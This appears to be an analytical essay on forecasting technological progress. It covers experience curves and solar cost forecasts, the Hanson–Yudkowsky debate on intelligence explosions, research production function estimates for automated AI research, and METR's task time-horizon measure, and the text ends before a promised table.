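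A partial model can leave out details only if they don't alter the relation it keeps under the change being studied. Friedman's example is a falling body. If we ignore the air, the distance an object falls is proportional to the square of the time. Friedman noted that this still works in air for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but not for a feather or for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. Sufficient statistics, random traders and Hulten's theorem depend on the same condition.

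## How well have simple trends predicted the cost of technologies?

For technologies that are improving, simple trends have predicted costs fairly well, and for solar power they did much better than detailed models of the energy system. But their errors grow quickly as they forecast further ahead, and researchers have tested them mostly on technologies that did become cheaper.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

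In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a regular rate. Forecasters now apply "Moore's law" to any technology whose cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. If the cost falls by 10% a year, for example, it is about 35% of the original after ten years.

Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It replaces time with cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. Each time cumulative production doubles, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 20, three doublings leave 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the original cost. In general,

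cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b),

where a is the cost of the first unit, and b is about 0.32 if each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The curve is also called a learning curve or experience curve, because one explanation is that people learn by making things. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only better ways of manufacturing a fixed design. Forecasters now apply his law to whole industries that keep changing their designs.

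Both laws are reduced-form in the loose sense, because neither represents the inventions or decisions that make a product cheaper.

### Tests against past costs

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six rules on 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. It used hindcasting, which means fitting each rule to the data available at a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. The rules were Moore's law, Wright's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a rule based on annual production, and two rules that combined several causes.

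Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law did nearly as well. The rule based on annual production was worse at short horizons. A rule that combined Moore's law with Wright's law fitted past data well, but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

Nagy and colleagues measured error as the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual costs, and found that the square root of this error typically grew by about 0.025 a year. Using data up to 2009, they predicted that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

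Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied Moore's law alone and derived a formula for how large its errors should be. In their version, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A forecaster estimates the constant from past changes and extends it from the latest cost. The expected squared error is then

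K²(τ + τ²/m),

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which does more damage the further ahead the forecaster extends it.

The table shows the typical error when K is 0.1, meaning a year's change in cost typically differs from the trend by about 10%. An error of 1.5 means the predicted cost is one and a half times the actual cost, or the actual cost is one and a half times the predicted cost.

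| Years ahead | Trend estimated from 5 yearly changes | Trend estimated from 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.88 |

The two terms are equal when τ = m. Once a forecaster looks further ahead than the record goes back, error in the trend matters more than future shocks. This is common with young technologies, and with newer measures such as the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

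Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to twenty years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, because an unusually good or bad year tended to be followed by another of the same kind. When they added one number to account for this, the same for every technology, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at almost all horizons. This match is only partly independent evidence, because they chose the number to fit these errors, although a single number had to fit twenty horizons. Beyond eleven years, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than predicted.

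These results are a good argument against requiring microfoundations for every forecast. Farmer and Lafond had no theory of why any of the technologies improved, yet they could forecast costs and estimate how wrong the forecasts would be.

### When the two laws disagree

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, compared the two laws again on 51 technologies. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though they gave it actual future production figures. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, which would add another source of error.

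Devendra Sahal had explained the similarity in 1979. If costs fall and cumulative production grows, each by a constant percentage a year, both laws hold. In Lafond and colleagues' data, the cost of solar panels fell by about 11% a year while cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years. The cost therefore fell by about 23% per doubling, and the two laws gave the same forecast as long as cumulative production kept growing at that rate. Annual production can vary a lot without breaking this pattern, because cumulative production is a running total and changes much more smoothly.

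The laws give different forecasts when production speeds up or slows down. Suppose cumulative production has been doubling every two years and the cost has fallen by 20% per doubling. The table shows the cost six years from now as a percentage of today's cost. The last column is for the case where half of the past fall (in logarithms) came from production and half from other causes, which continue at a pace that doesn't depend on production.

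| Cumulative production now doubles | Moore's law | Wright's law | Half from production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two years, as before | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Every four years | 51 | 72 | 61 |
| Every year | 51 | 26 | 37 |

A government considering a subsidy for solar panels needs to know which column is right. Wright's law can predict the subsidy's effect only if production causes costs to fall. Part of the correlation could arise because lower costs increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

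The Second World War provides a way to separate the two. The American government ordered aircraft and ships because it needed them, so falling costs can't explain the rise in production. Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Farmer studied this episode. According to a summary by RethinkX, a technology forecasting group, they found that cumulative production explained about half of the fall in costs, and other factors that changed over time explained the rest. If the same is true of solar panels, a subsidy would reduce their cost, but by less than Wright's law predicts.

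### Solar power

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82. Few technologies have kept getting cheaper for so long, and the forecasts that governments relied on failed to predict much of the fall.

Many of those forecasts came from integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, the energy system and the climate together. These models typically find the cheapest combination of technologies that meets a climate target. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would have brought costs down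 to 77% of their original level, while the actual rate brought them down to 20%.

The teams called these results projections rather than forecasts because each depended on assumptions about policy. But Way and colleagues also found that projected costs were too high in the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation.

Many of the models already included Wright's law. Under this law, building solar panels makes them cheaper, so a model may project that they will be built faster than any real industry could build them. Modellers prevented this by limiting how fast solar power could grow and by setting a floor below which its cost could not fall. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Way and colleagues knew of no empirical evidence for such floors, and they noted that a forecast published in 2010 using Wright's law without these constraints came much closer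 to the 2020 cost.

The failure of the detailed models is weak evidence against modelling mechanisms in general, because the models went wrong partly through constraints that their builders added without good evidence. Every one of those constraints made solar power look more expensive. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 paper, reports that many of the projections used in energy models are still too pessimistic about solar power and batteries.

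Simple trends have also underestimated the fall in solar costs. Farmer and Lafond expected the price of solar panels to keep falling by about 10% a year from $0.82 a watt in 2013, which implies about $0.27 in 2024, in 2013 dollars. By the end of 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for roughly $0.10 a watt in 2024 dollars. That price was still within their method's 95% range for 2024, but the range runs from about $0.06 to $1.24, so this is a weak test of the method.

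The fall was also uneven. Costs rose for a few years before 2009 because materials became more expensive, and Quartz reported another rise in early 2021, when the price of polysilicon, the main raw material, rose sharply. The downward trend continued after both rises.

In the best available comparison, simple models predicted technology costs better than experts did. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Forecasts based on Moore's law or Wright's law had central estimates closer to the actual costs than the experts' forecasts did, and their ranges included those costs more often. But experts and models both underestimated progress for almost every technology. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the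 pace of technological change*, the researchers cautioned that they had studied one period and a group of related technologies. A single surprise, such as unexpectedly strong government support for clean energy, could have affected all six.

Expert forecasts tend to be overconfident more generally. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that actual costs and performance too often fall outside the ranges that experts give. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, suggested to Quartz that experts avoid predicting very large cost falls because they fear ridicule, even though solar power has already had such a fall.

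### What do explanations of learning curves add?

An explanation of why costs fall can improve a forecast if it predicts when the trend will change, or how fast a technology with no track record will improve. Otherwise it may be useful for policy without changing the forecast.

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, divided the fall in solar module costs among its causes. They began with an equation for the cost of a module in terms of variables such as its efficiency, the amount of silicon it uses and the price of that silicon. In a much simpler version,

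cost per watt = cost per square metre / watts per square metre.

Suppose a module costs $100 per square metre and produces 100 watts per square metre, so a watt costs $1. Later it costs $75 and produces 150 watts, so a watt costs $0.50. Better efficiency alone would have saved 33 cents and cheaper manufacturing alone would have saved 25, which adds up to more than the 50 cents actually saved. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so the two contributions add up to the total. Efficiency then accounts for 58% of the fall and cheaper manufacturing for 42%.

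Kavlak and colleagues found that efficiency was the largest technical cause of the fall in solar module costs between 1980 and 2012, accounting for almost a quarter of it. Among broader causes, research and development mattered most over the whole period, but economies of scale became more important after 2001. According to MIT News, they concluded that government policies to expand the market had played a critical role. This gives some support to using Wright's law for policy, although much of the benefit of a larger market came from scale and private research rather than from workers learning on the job.

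The analysis mainly explained a fall that had already happened, but its cost equation can also help with forecasts. Commercial modules now convert about 22% of sunlight into electricity, and a conventional silicon cell cannot convert more than about 29%. Better efficiency can therefore cut the cost per watt by only about another quarter, unless manufacturers switch to a different kind of cell. For costs to fall much further, most of the savings must come from elsewhere. Such savings are still possible, and the modellers who set floors for solar costs were wrong to assume otherwise.

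James McNerney and colleagues tried to explain Wright's law in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009). In their model, a product consists of many parts, and changing one part means changing the others that depend on it. Engineers repeatedly pick a part, try random new versions of it and its dependent parts, and keep the new versions if they cost less in total.

Suppose each change replaces three parts at once, and the cost of each new part is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. Each time the total cost of the three parts halves, the chance that a random set of replacements will be cheaper falls by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the next halving takes about eight times as many attempts. If the number of attempts is proportional to production, cumulative production has to double three times to halve the cost, so the cost falls by about 21% per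 doubling. If each part could be changed separately, the cost would fall by 50% per doubling.

The model explains why a product with many interdependent parts should improve more slowly. It doesn't explain when improvement will stop, because it assumes the cost of a part can get as close to zero as we like. It also adds little to the forecast for a technology with a long record, because the percentage fall in cost per doubling already summarises the effect of the design, just as k summarised the two slopes in the formula for the cost of a tax.

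A product's design is more useful for forecasting its cost when there is no record of past costs to fit a trend to. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Katrin Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each project has to customise them. They used the records of existing technologies to convert these ratings into a range of learning rates. When they applied the method to solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the predicted cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. In this case, an idea about mechanism produced forecasts that a fitted trend could not. But the test covered only three technologies, and a wide range can overlap with actual costs without being very informative.

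A forecaster who knows the learning rate must still decide whose production counts towards each design's learning. Suppose two rival designs have each reached a cumulative production of 1 gigawatt, and costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. The first design then grows to 8 gigawatts while the second stays at 1. If each design learns only from its own production, the first falls to 51% of its original cost and the second's cost doesn't change. If they learn from each other completely, both fall to 62%. *The structure of technological learning* found that such choices can greatly change forecasts for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, and argued that they deserve as much scrutiny as the learning rate. A forecaster might need to know something about how companies share knowledge, but wouldn't need to model individual engineers.

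### Trends that failed

Computer processor speed is a clear case of a trend that stopped. A fast desktop processor ran at about 100 megahertz in 1994 and 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 38-fold increase. By 2014 the speed was still only about 4 gigahertz, whereas another decade of growth at the same rate would have brought it to about 140 gigahertz.

The earlier trend had depended on whether engineers could lower the voltage each time they made transistors smaller. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and its speed. When engineers reduced a transistor's width and voltage to 0.7 of their former values, its capacitance also fell to 0.7, and it could run 1.4 times as fast. Its power use therefore fell by about half (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.48). Since the transistor also took up half the area, the chip produced no more heat per square millimetre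 than before.

By about 2004, engineers could not lower the voltage much further, because the transistors would have leaked too much current when switched off. At a fixed voltage, shrinking the transistors and speeding them up as before would have doubled the heat per square millimetre, because each transistor would have used about the same power in half the space. Manufacturers instead stopped raising the speed and put several processors on each chip.

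Past speeds alone gave little warning of this. Someone who knew why speeds were rising could have watched the voltage and expected the rise to falter. The number of transistors per chip kept growing after 2004, and the same knowledge would have helped to predict that too.

Nuclear power departed from the expected pattern in a different way, by becoming more expensive. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants rose by a factor of two or three over several decades, while experts' forecasts were consistently too low by a factor of about three. A trend fitted to past nuclear costs could have predicted further increases. The mistake was to assume that nuclear power would get cheaper with experience because other technologies had.

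Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, which left 53 for their main test. They chose these using each technology's full record, including years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. Someone forecasting at the time could not have done that, so the test may make Moore's law look more reliable than it was. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their data, which came mostly from published learning curves. Researchers have less reason to publish a learning curve for a product that never became cheaper.

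According to Way and colleagues, the cost of the vast majority of technologies has stayed roughly constant after inflation. Carbon capture and storage, for example, has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use. A long record of falling costs is therefore good evidence that a technology will keep getting cheaper for some years, but forecasters should not assume that a technology will get cheaper just because it is new.

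## Do trends in computing survive once machines do the research?

Trends in computing probably won't keep their old pace once machines do the research. Moore's law describes progress made by human engineers, and a forecaster who extends it into a period when computers design computers assumes that changing the designer won't change the pace. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends largely on how quickly research gets harder.

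Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about this on a blog in 2008 while debating the "intelligence explosion". This is I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) later described a basic tension in such debates between the Lucas critique and the outside view, which means forecasting from the record of similar past cases without reasoning about the details of the present one.

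### Hanson's growth modes

Experiments support the outside view. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining this year's trips. Imagining the trips in more detail makes their predictions more optimistic and less accurate.

Hanson applied this approach to all of history, which he described as long periods of steady growth, or growth modes, separated by rare, sudden accelerations. He counted perhaps four accelerations: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He concluded in 2008, from the statistics of these transitions, that another might already be overdue. The change would take a few years at most, after which the world economy would double every week to every month. The economy now doubles about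 every fifteen years, so it would grow roughly 180 to 780 times as fast.

Hanson also had a mechanism in mind. If companies could run software copies of human brains, which he called "ems", they could turn computers into skilled workers almost immediately. But his growth forecast came from the historical pattern and didn't depend on ems.

He thought it was far too easy to invent new mechanisms and abstractions, and that they should prove useful "nearby", in cases we know well, before anyone relies on them for a distant future. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Whence Your Abstractions?*, he added that his own abstractions came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades.

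Yudkowsky objected that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category comes close to assuming the conclusion. He used the example of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. We could predict this because other people who drank it died, or because we know what the poison does where nerves meet muscles, which would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock before. One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's central concept, the "optimization process", was just as broad as Hanson's category.

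### Faster engineers

Yudkowsky once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's law in which a $1,000 computer matched the human brain, then exceeded it a thousandfold and later a billionfold, all on the same trend. He asked why the pace would stay the same once such powerful minds existed. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. He also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the machines' ability to improve them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match.

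In his view, chips improve because engineers work on them, so faster engineers should produce faster progress. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers themselves run on computers, they work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the second takes only 9 months. The third takes 4.5 months, and so on:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + ... = 36 months.

Each doubling takes half the time left before month 36, so infinitely many doublings fit into three years. Real computers would reach physical limits first, and Yudkowsky didn't believe the figure. He took the calculation as a reason to expect progress much faster than the old trend as long as improvements remained available.

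Yudkowsky made the same point with a more extreme case. A mind that thinks a million times as fast as a human does a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be odd if such minds still needed 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. But they might need much longer than their thinking speed suggests, because they would have to wait for experiments and factories. Yudkowsky acknowledged that fast minds would also need fast tools.

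The argument has the same form as the one about expected inflation and the Phillips curve. The speed of human thought didn't change during the history of Moore's law, so a chart of chip performance can't show what would happen if it did.

### Reference classes and missing factors

Yudkowsky's main complaint about the outside view was that everyone who takes it picks a different reference class, the set of past cases meant to resemble the new one. Hanson chose farming and industry, Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and someone in an online discussion chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", which had a success rate of 0%. The experiments that support the outside view concern projects much like earlier ones, such as this year's Christmas shopping. Yudkowsky expected the outside view to work less well when the new case differs from the old ones more than the old ones differ from each other.

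He also thought Hanson's answers were too precise. Hanson's own record gives this criticism some support. In 1998 he predicted that the economy would double every month to every year after the next transition. In 2008 he predicted every week to every month. In a later statement, quoted in the blog post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he predicted every few months or faster, after a transition lasting about a decade instead of a few years. Any of these growth rates would transform the world, but his predictions shifted even though the history behind them had hardly changed.

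*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks for a rule about when extrapolation is allowed. Nobody would use the history of economic growth to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would wipe out humanity. The post argues that we know the trend is irrelevant only because we have already thought about what bombs do. A reply in the comments, evidently from Hanson, objects that the post offers no other basis for estimating how fast AI will progress. The objection is fair, because we can't get a date from a mechanism without numbers.

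The two men also disagreed about what a model may leave out. Hanson's em economy grows by adding more workers of human ability. Yudkowsky thought that faster, larger or better-designed minds would matter far more. He argued that a hundred people can't do in one year everything that ten people can do in ten, and that no number of chimpanzees can replace a human engineer. Hanson replied that leaving these factors out of a formal model didn't mean he thought they were negligible. It is reasonable to neglect important factors, he wrote, and "it is usually impossible not to do so." Yudkowsky agreed, but said the factors missing from this model would all speed up growth, so its result was predictably too low.

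Yudkowsky's answer is a useful test for any partial model. We should widen a forecast's range if we don't know which way the missing factors push, and also move its centre if we do. But the 36-month calculation fails this test because it leaves out the growing difficulty of research, and that omission would make the progress it predicts too fast.

### Adding the difficulty of research

A research production function gives the rate of technical progress from research input and the level of technology already reached. A common version, leaving out a constant, is

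growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is the level of technology, such as the computing power of a chip or the efficiency of AI software, and L is research input. In some versions, such as the one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), research input combines labour with computing power. λ measures how much progress speeds up when research input rises, and is below 1 if additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology improves.

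If technology has been growing at a steady rate, research input must have been growing just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. That means

λ × (growth of L) = β × (growth of A),

and so the ratio r = λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input. If technology improved by 30% a year while research input grew by 20% a year, r is 1.5.

Now suppose that machines do all the research and that L rises in proportion to A, because technology that is twice as good provides twice as much research. Replacing L with A in the equation gives

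growth rate of A = A^(λ − β).

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 (that is, if λ is greater than β), stays steady if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. The next table repeats Yudkowsky's calculation with rising difficulty included, with λ set to 1 and the first doubling kept at 18 months.

| β | r | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
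| 0 | infinite | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 36 months |
| 0.2 | 5 | 18 | 10.3 | 5.9 | 42 months |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 18 | 14.3 | 11.3 | 87 months |
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 18 | 36 | 72 | no limit |

The top row is Yudkowsky's calculation, which assumes that research never gets harder. A small increase in difficulty barely changes the result, but a larger one turns the explosion into a slowdown.

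Yudkowsky illustrated this kind of threshold with the first nuclear reactor. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod from a pile of uranium and graphite. Each time they pulled it further out, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Before the last pull, Fermi predicted that the number would keep rising, and it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. Extrapolating from the earlier pulls would have given the wrong answer. Fermi got it right because he understood how many further neutrons each neutron would produce, and knew that this number was about to exceed 1. Yudkowsky warned that nobody understands AI nearly as well as Fermi understood uranium.

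The research production function is a compromise between Hanson's approach and Yudkowsky's. It includes research input as a cause of progress, which a trend in time leaves out, so it can predict what happens when that input suddenly grows. But it doesn't model individual scientists or companies, and nobody has derived λ and β from anyone's choices. Only r is needed to tell whether progress accelerates, which is the kind of simplification Marschak recommended. The function's predictions depend on the equation still holding after machines replace human researchers, and past data can't establish that it will.

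### How large is r?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues against an intelligence explosion mainly on the grounds that research gets harder as it progresses. He compares it to fishing in a pond where the easy fish get caught first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but to fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad doubts that machine researchers could escape this problem, because it comes from the subject itself, whoever studies it.

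His example from computing is that research on chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. This means the research got harder, but not that r is below 1. Companies kept the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years by putting 18 times as much effort into research. Over those 43 years, transistors doubled about 21 times and research input only about four times, so r was about 5. If research input had doubled every time the number of transistors did, progress would have accelerated. Yudkowsky had already noted informally that computing power was doubling faster than Intel's investment in research. The weak point is that a chip with twice as many transistors may not do twice as much useful research.

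For technology across the whole economy, r appears to be much lower. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses values of 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, which give an r of about 0.31. An r below 1 means that progress could not sustain its own acceleration, but AI could still speed it up enormously if research input grew for other reasons, such as companies buying more computers. By the paper's calculation with the same values, fivefold annual growth in the effective number of researchers would raise the level of technology about fiftyfold in a decade, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress.

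Estimates of r for AI software lie between these extremes. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to calculate central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report these estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels after full automation and there were no other obstacles.

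The inputs to such estimates are very uncertain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected published figures for how fast AI software is becoming more efficient, meaning how quickly the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability is falling. Several of them imply improvement by a factor of between 2.5 and 10 a year at the largest scales. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown by a factor of two to three a year. Dividing one growth rate by the other, both in logarithms, gives these rough values of r:

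| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Staff doubles each year | Staff triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3.5 times | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

The figures cover different years and parts of the training process, and not all staff do research. Companies' computing power grew even faster than their staff, so counting computing power as a research input would lower all six values. Most values in the table are above 1, but the data don't rule out a value below 1.

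A second difficulty is that the estimates would have to hold over a very wide range of software efficiency. With λ at 1 and r at 1.5, progress becomes ten times as fast only after software has become 1,000 times as efficient. With r at 1.2, software must become a million times as efficient. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to match one early benchmark, the performance of the 2019 model GPT-2, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. A tenfold acceleration therefore requires r to stay roughly constant over a range at least comparable to the improvement observed in those seven years, and possibly far larger. For this reason, Thorstad's demand for strong evidence of *sustained* acceleration is more persuasive than his evidence that research gets harder.

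He also points out that one slow step can limit the whole process, just as bottlenecks can limit AI's effect on economic output. Chan and colleagues accept that hard-to-automate tasks, long training runs and shortages of data or computing power might all hold back progress, and they describe the evidence as preliminary. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits r into one return for making AI systems more efficient and another for making them more capable. In its model, an explosion requires both returns to be above 1, so a favourable average could hide a return that is too low.

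People still do much of the research, and L does not rise in proportion to A. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculated that, for progress to sustain its own acceleration, each one-point rise on a standard index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and noted that it has been rising. This rough calculation suggests that the feedback is substantial but not yet self-sustaining.

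### When population stopped following income

The longest trend in this debate is the growth of world output. In 2020, David Roodman published a model fitted to estimates of output over roughly the last 12,000 years. In his model, the growth rate tends to rise as output rises, subject to random shocks. Growth of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the 36-month sum, and the model's central estimate for that date was 2047. Roodman took the result as a sign that very fast growth, or some other great disruption, was more plausible than the steady growth of recent decades suggests, though he did not expect infinite output.

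The research production function could explain the long acceleration. For most of history, better technology let the world feed more people, and more people had more ideas. Research input therefore rose with technology, as it would if machines did the research. In the last two centuries this link broke, because families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Since the 1960s, world population growth has slowed and world output growth has stopped accelerating.

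A model of output alone leaves out births, so it can represent the slowdown only as bad luck. An earlier forecast failed for the same reason. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated the accelerating growth of world population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

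AI might restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers, because a richer world could buy more machine researchers without waiting for children to grow up. This bears on Yudkowsky's complaint about reference classes, since a forecaster has to choose between extending the last century of output, which suggests steady growth, and the last 12,000 years, which suggest acceleration. The history of population gives a reason to extend the longer record if machines can do research, and the shorter one otherwise. It doesn't show that r is high enough for the acceleration to resume.

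### Gears

John Wentworth argued more generally for modelling mechanisms in *Gears vs Behavior*, a forum post. He imagines a box with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams compete to predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's, using hundreds of thousands of observations, and the best model is extremely accurate. But the model doesn't show whether the box contains three gears or five. If a motor turns the crank faster than any hand could, or a switch disconnects the gears, the model may fail, but someone who has looked inside the box can predict the result.

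Wentworth says a model has gears if its predictions about the inside of a system could be false even when all its predictions about the system's outward behaviour are right. In one of his examples, the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times in the nineteenth century and found that they were slightly biased. Anyone could use the frequencies to predict later rolls. The physicist E. T. Jaynes combined the frequencies with knowledge of how people make dice, and inferred that the white die was a little shorter between the faces marked 3 and 4. If the die still existed, we could check this with calipers.

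Wentworth concedes that a model without gears can predict very well if data are abundant and conditions don't change. *Gears-Level* also quotes Valentine, who wrote an earlier post on the idea, as warning that "Gears-ness is not the same as goodness". But Wentworth is too generous when he presents microfounded macroeconomics as a standard example of gears. A representative household fails his test because anyone who looks inside the economy finds millions of different households.

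Matt Simpson took a more practical view of microfoundations in a comment on Econlib (2009), which he reposted as *Macroeconomics, the Lucas Critique*. He thought they matter only because they help models predict, and that modellers must weigh this against the extra work. His claim that models with microfoundations tend to predict better in all fields is too strong, given how well AI models without explicit physics forecast ordinary weather. A reader of the repost made a narrower claim that holds up better. He wrote that steady growth of the world economy is a good everyday expectation, but that explaining it by population, energy and new technology would give us a better idea of when it might stop.

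The research production function has a few gears by Wentworth's test. A given value of r implies that research input grew at a certain rate, which anyone with the records can check, whereas Moore's law makes no prediction about how many people work on chips. For AI, most of those records are inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software is improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Forecasters could then measure whether r changes as machines take over more of the work, instead of assuming it stays the same.

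## What can the trend in AI task length show on its own?

The trend in AI task length is enough on its own for a reasonable forecast, perhaps a year ahead, of the length of self-contained software tasks that AI systems will complete half the time. It isn't enough to predict when they will do as well on ordinary work, or to identify what would make the trend speed up or stop.

Forecasters need only test results and release dates to extend the trend in task length, whereas the research production function requires figures for research input, most of which AI companies keep private. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, publishes the data for the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%,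 where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. The trend is a reduced-form model because it relates the time horizon directly to the date, and it is the leading model of this kind for AI progress.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. David Rein, one of the researchers, gives examples in Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Choosing which of several files is likely to contain a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network whose internal representations of words have been scrambled takes an engineer about eight hours.

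METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the average. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR relies on experts' estimates instead.

Each AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length t:

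chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here h is the 50% horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and k is 0.6, the system succeeds on 70% of 15-minute tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks. Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

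A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

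Human time is a debatable measure of difficulty, and Marcus called the premise flawed in *The latest AI scaling graph*. Filan pointed out to Rein that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may each take a couple of minutes for people who can do them, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out and measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, because AI systems could already answer very hard questions while failing at longer, easier jobs. The measure also has empirical support, since METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the original study, reports that the time human experts take strongly predicts whether a model succeeds.

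### How fast is the horizon growing?

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded horizons for several leading models. The table's last row is METR's later result for Claude Mythos Preview.

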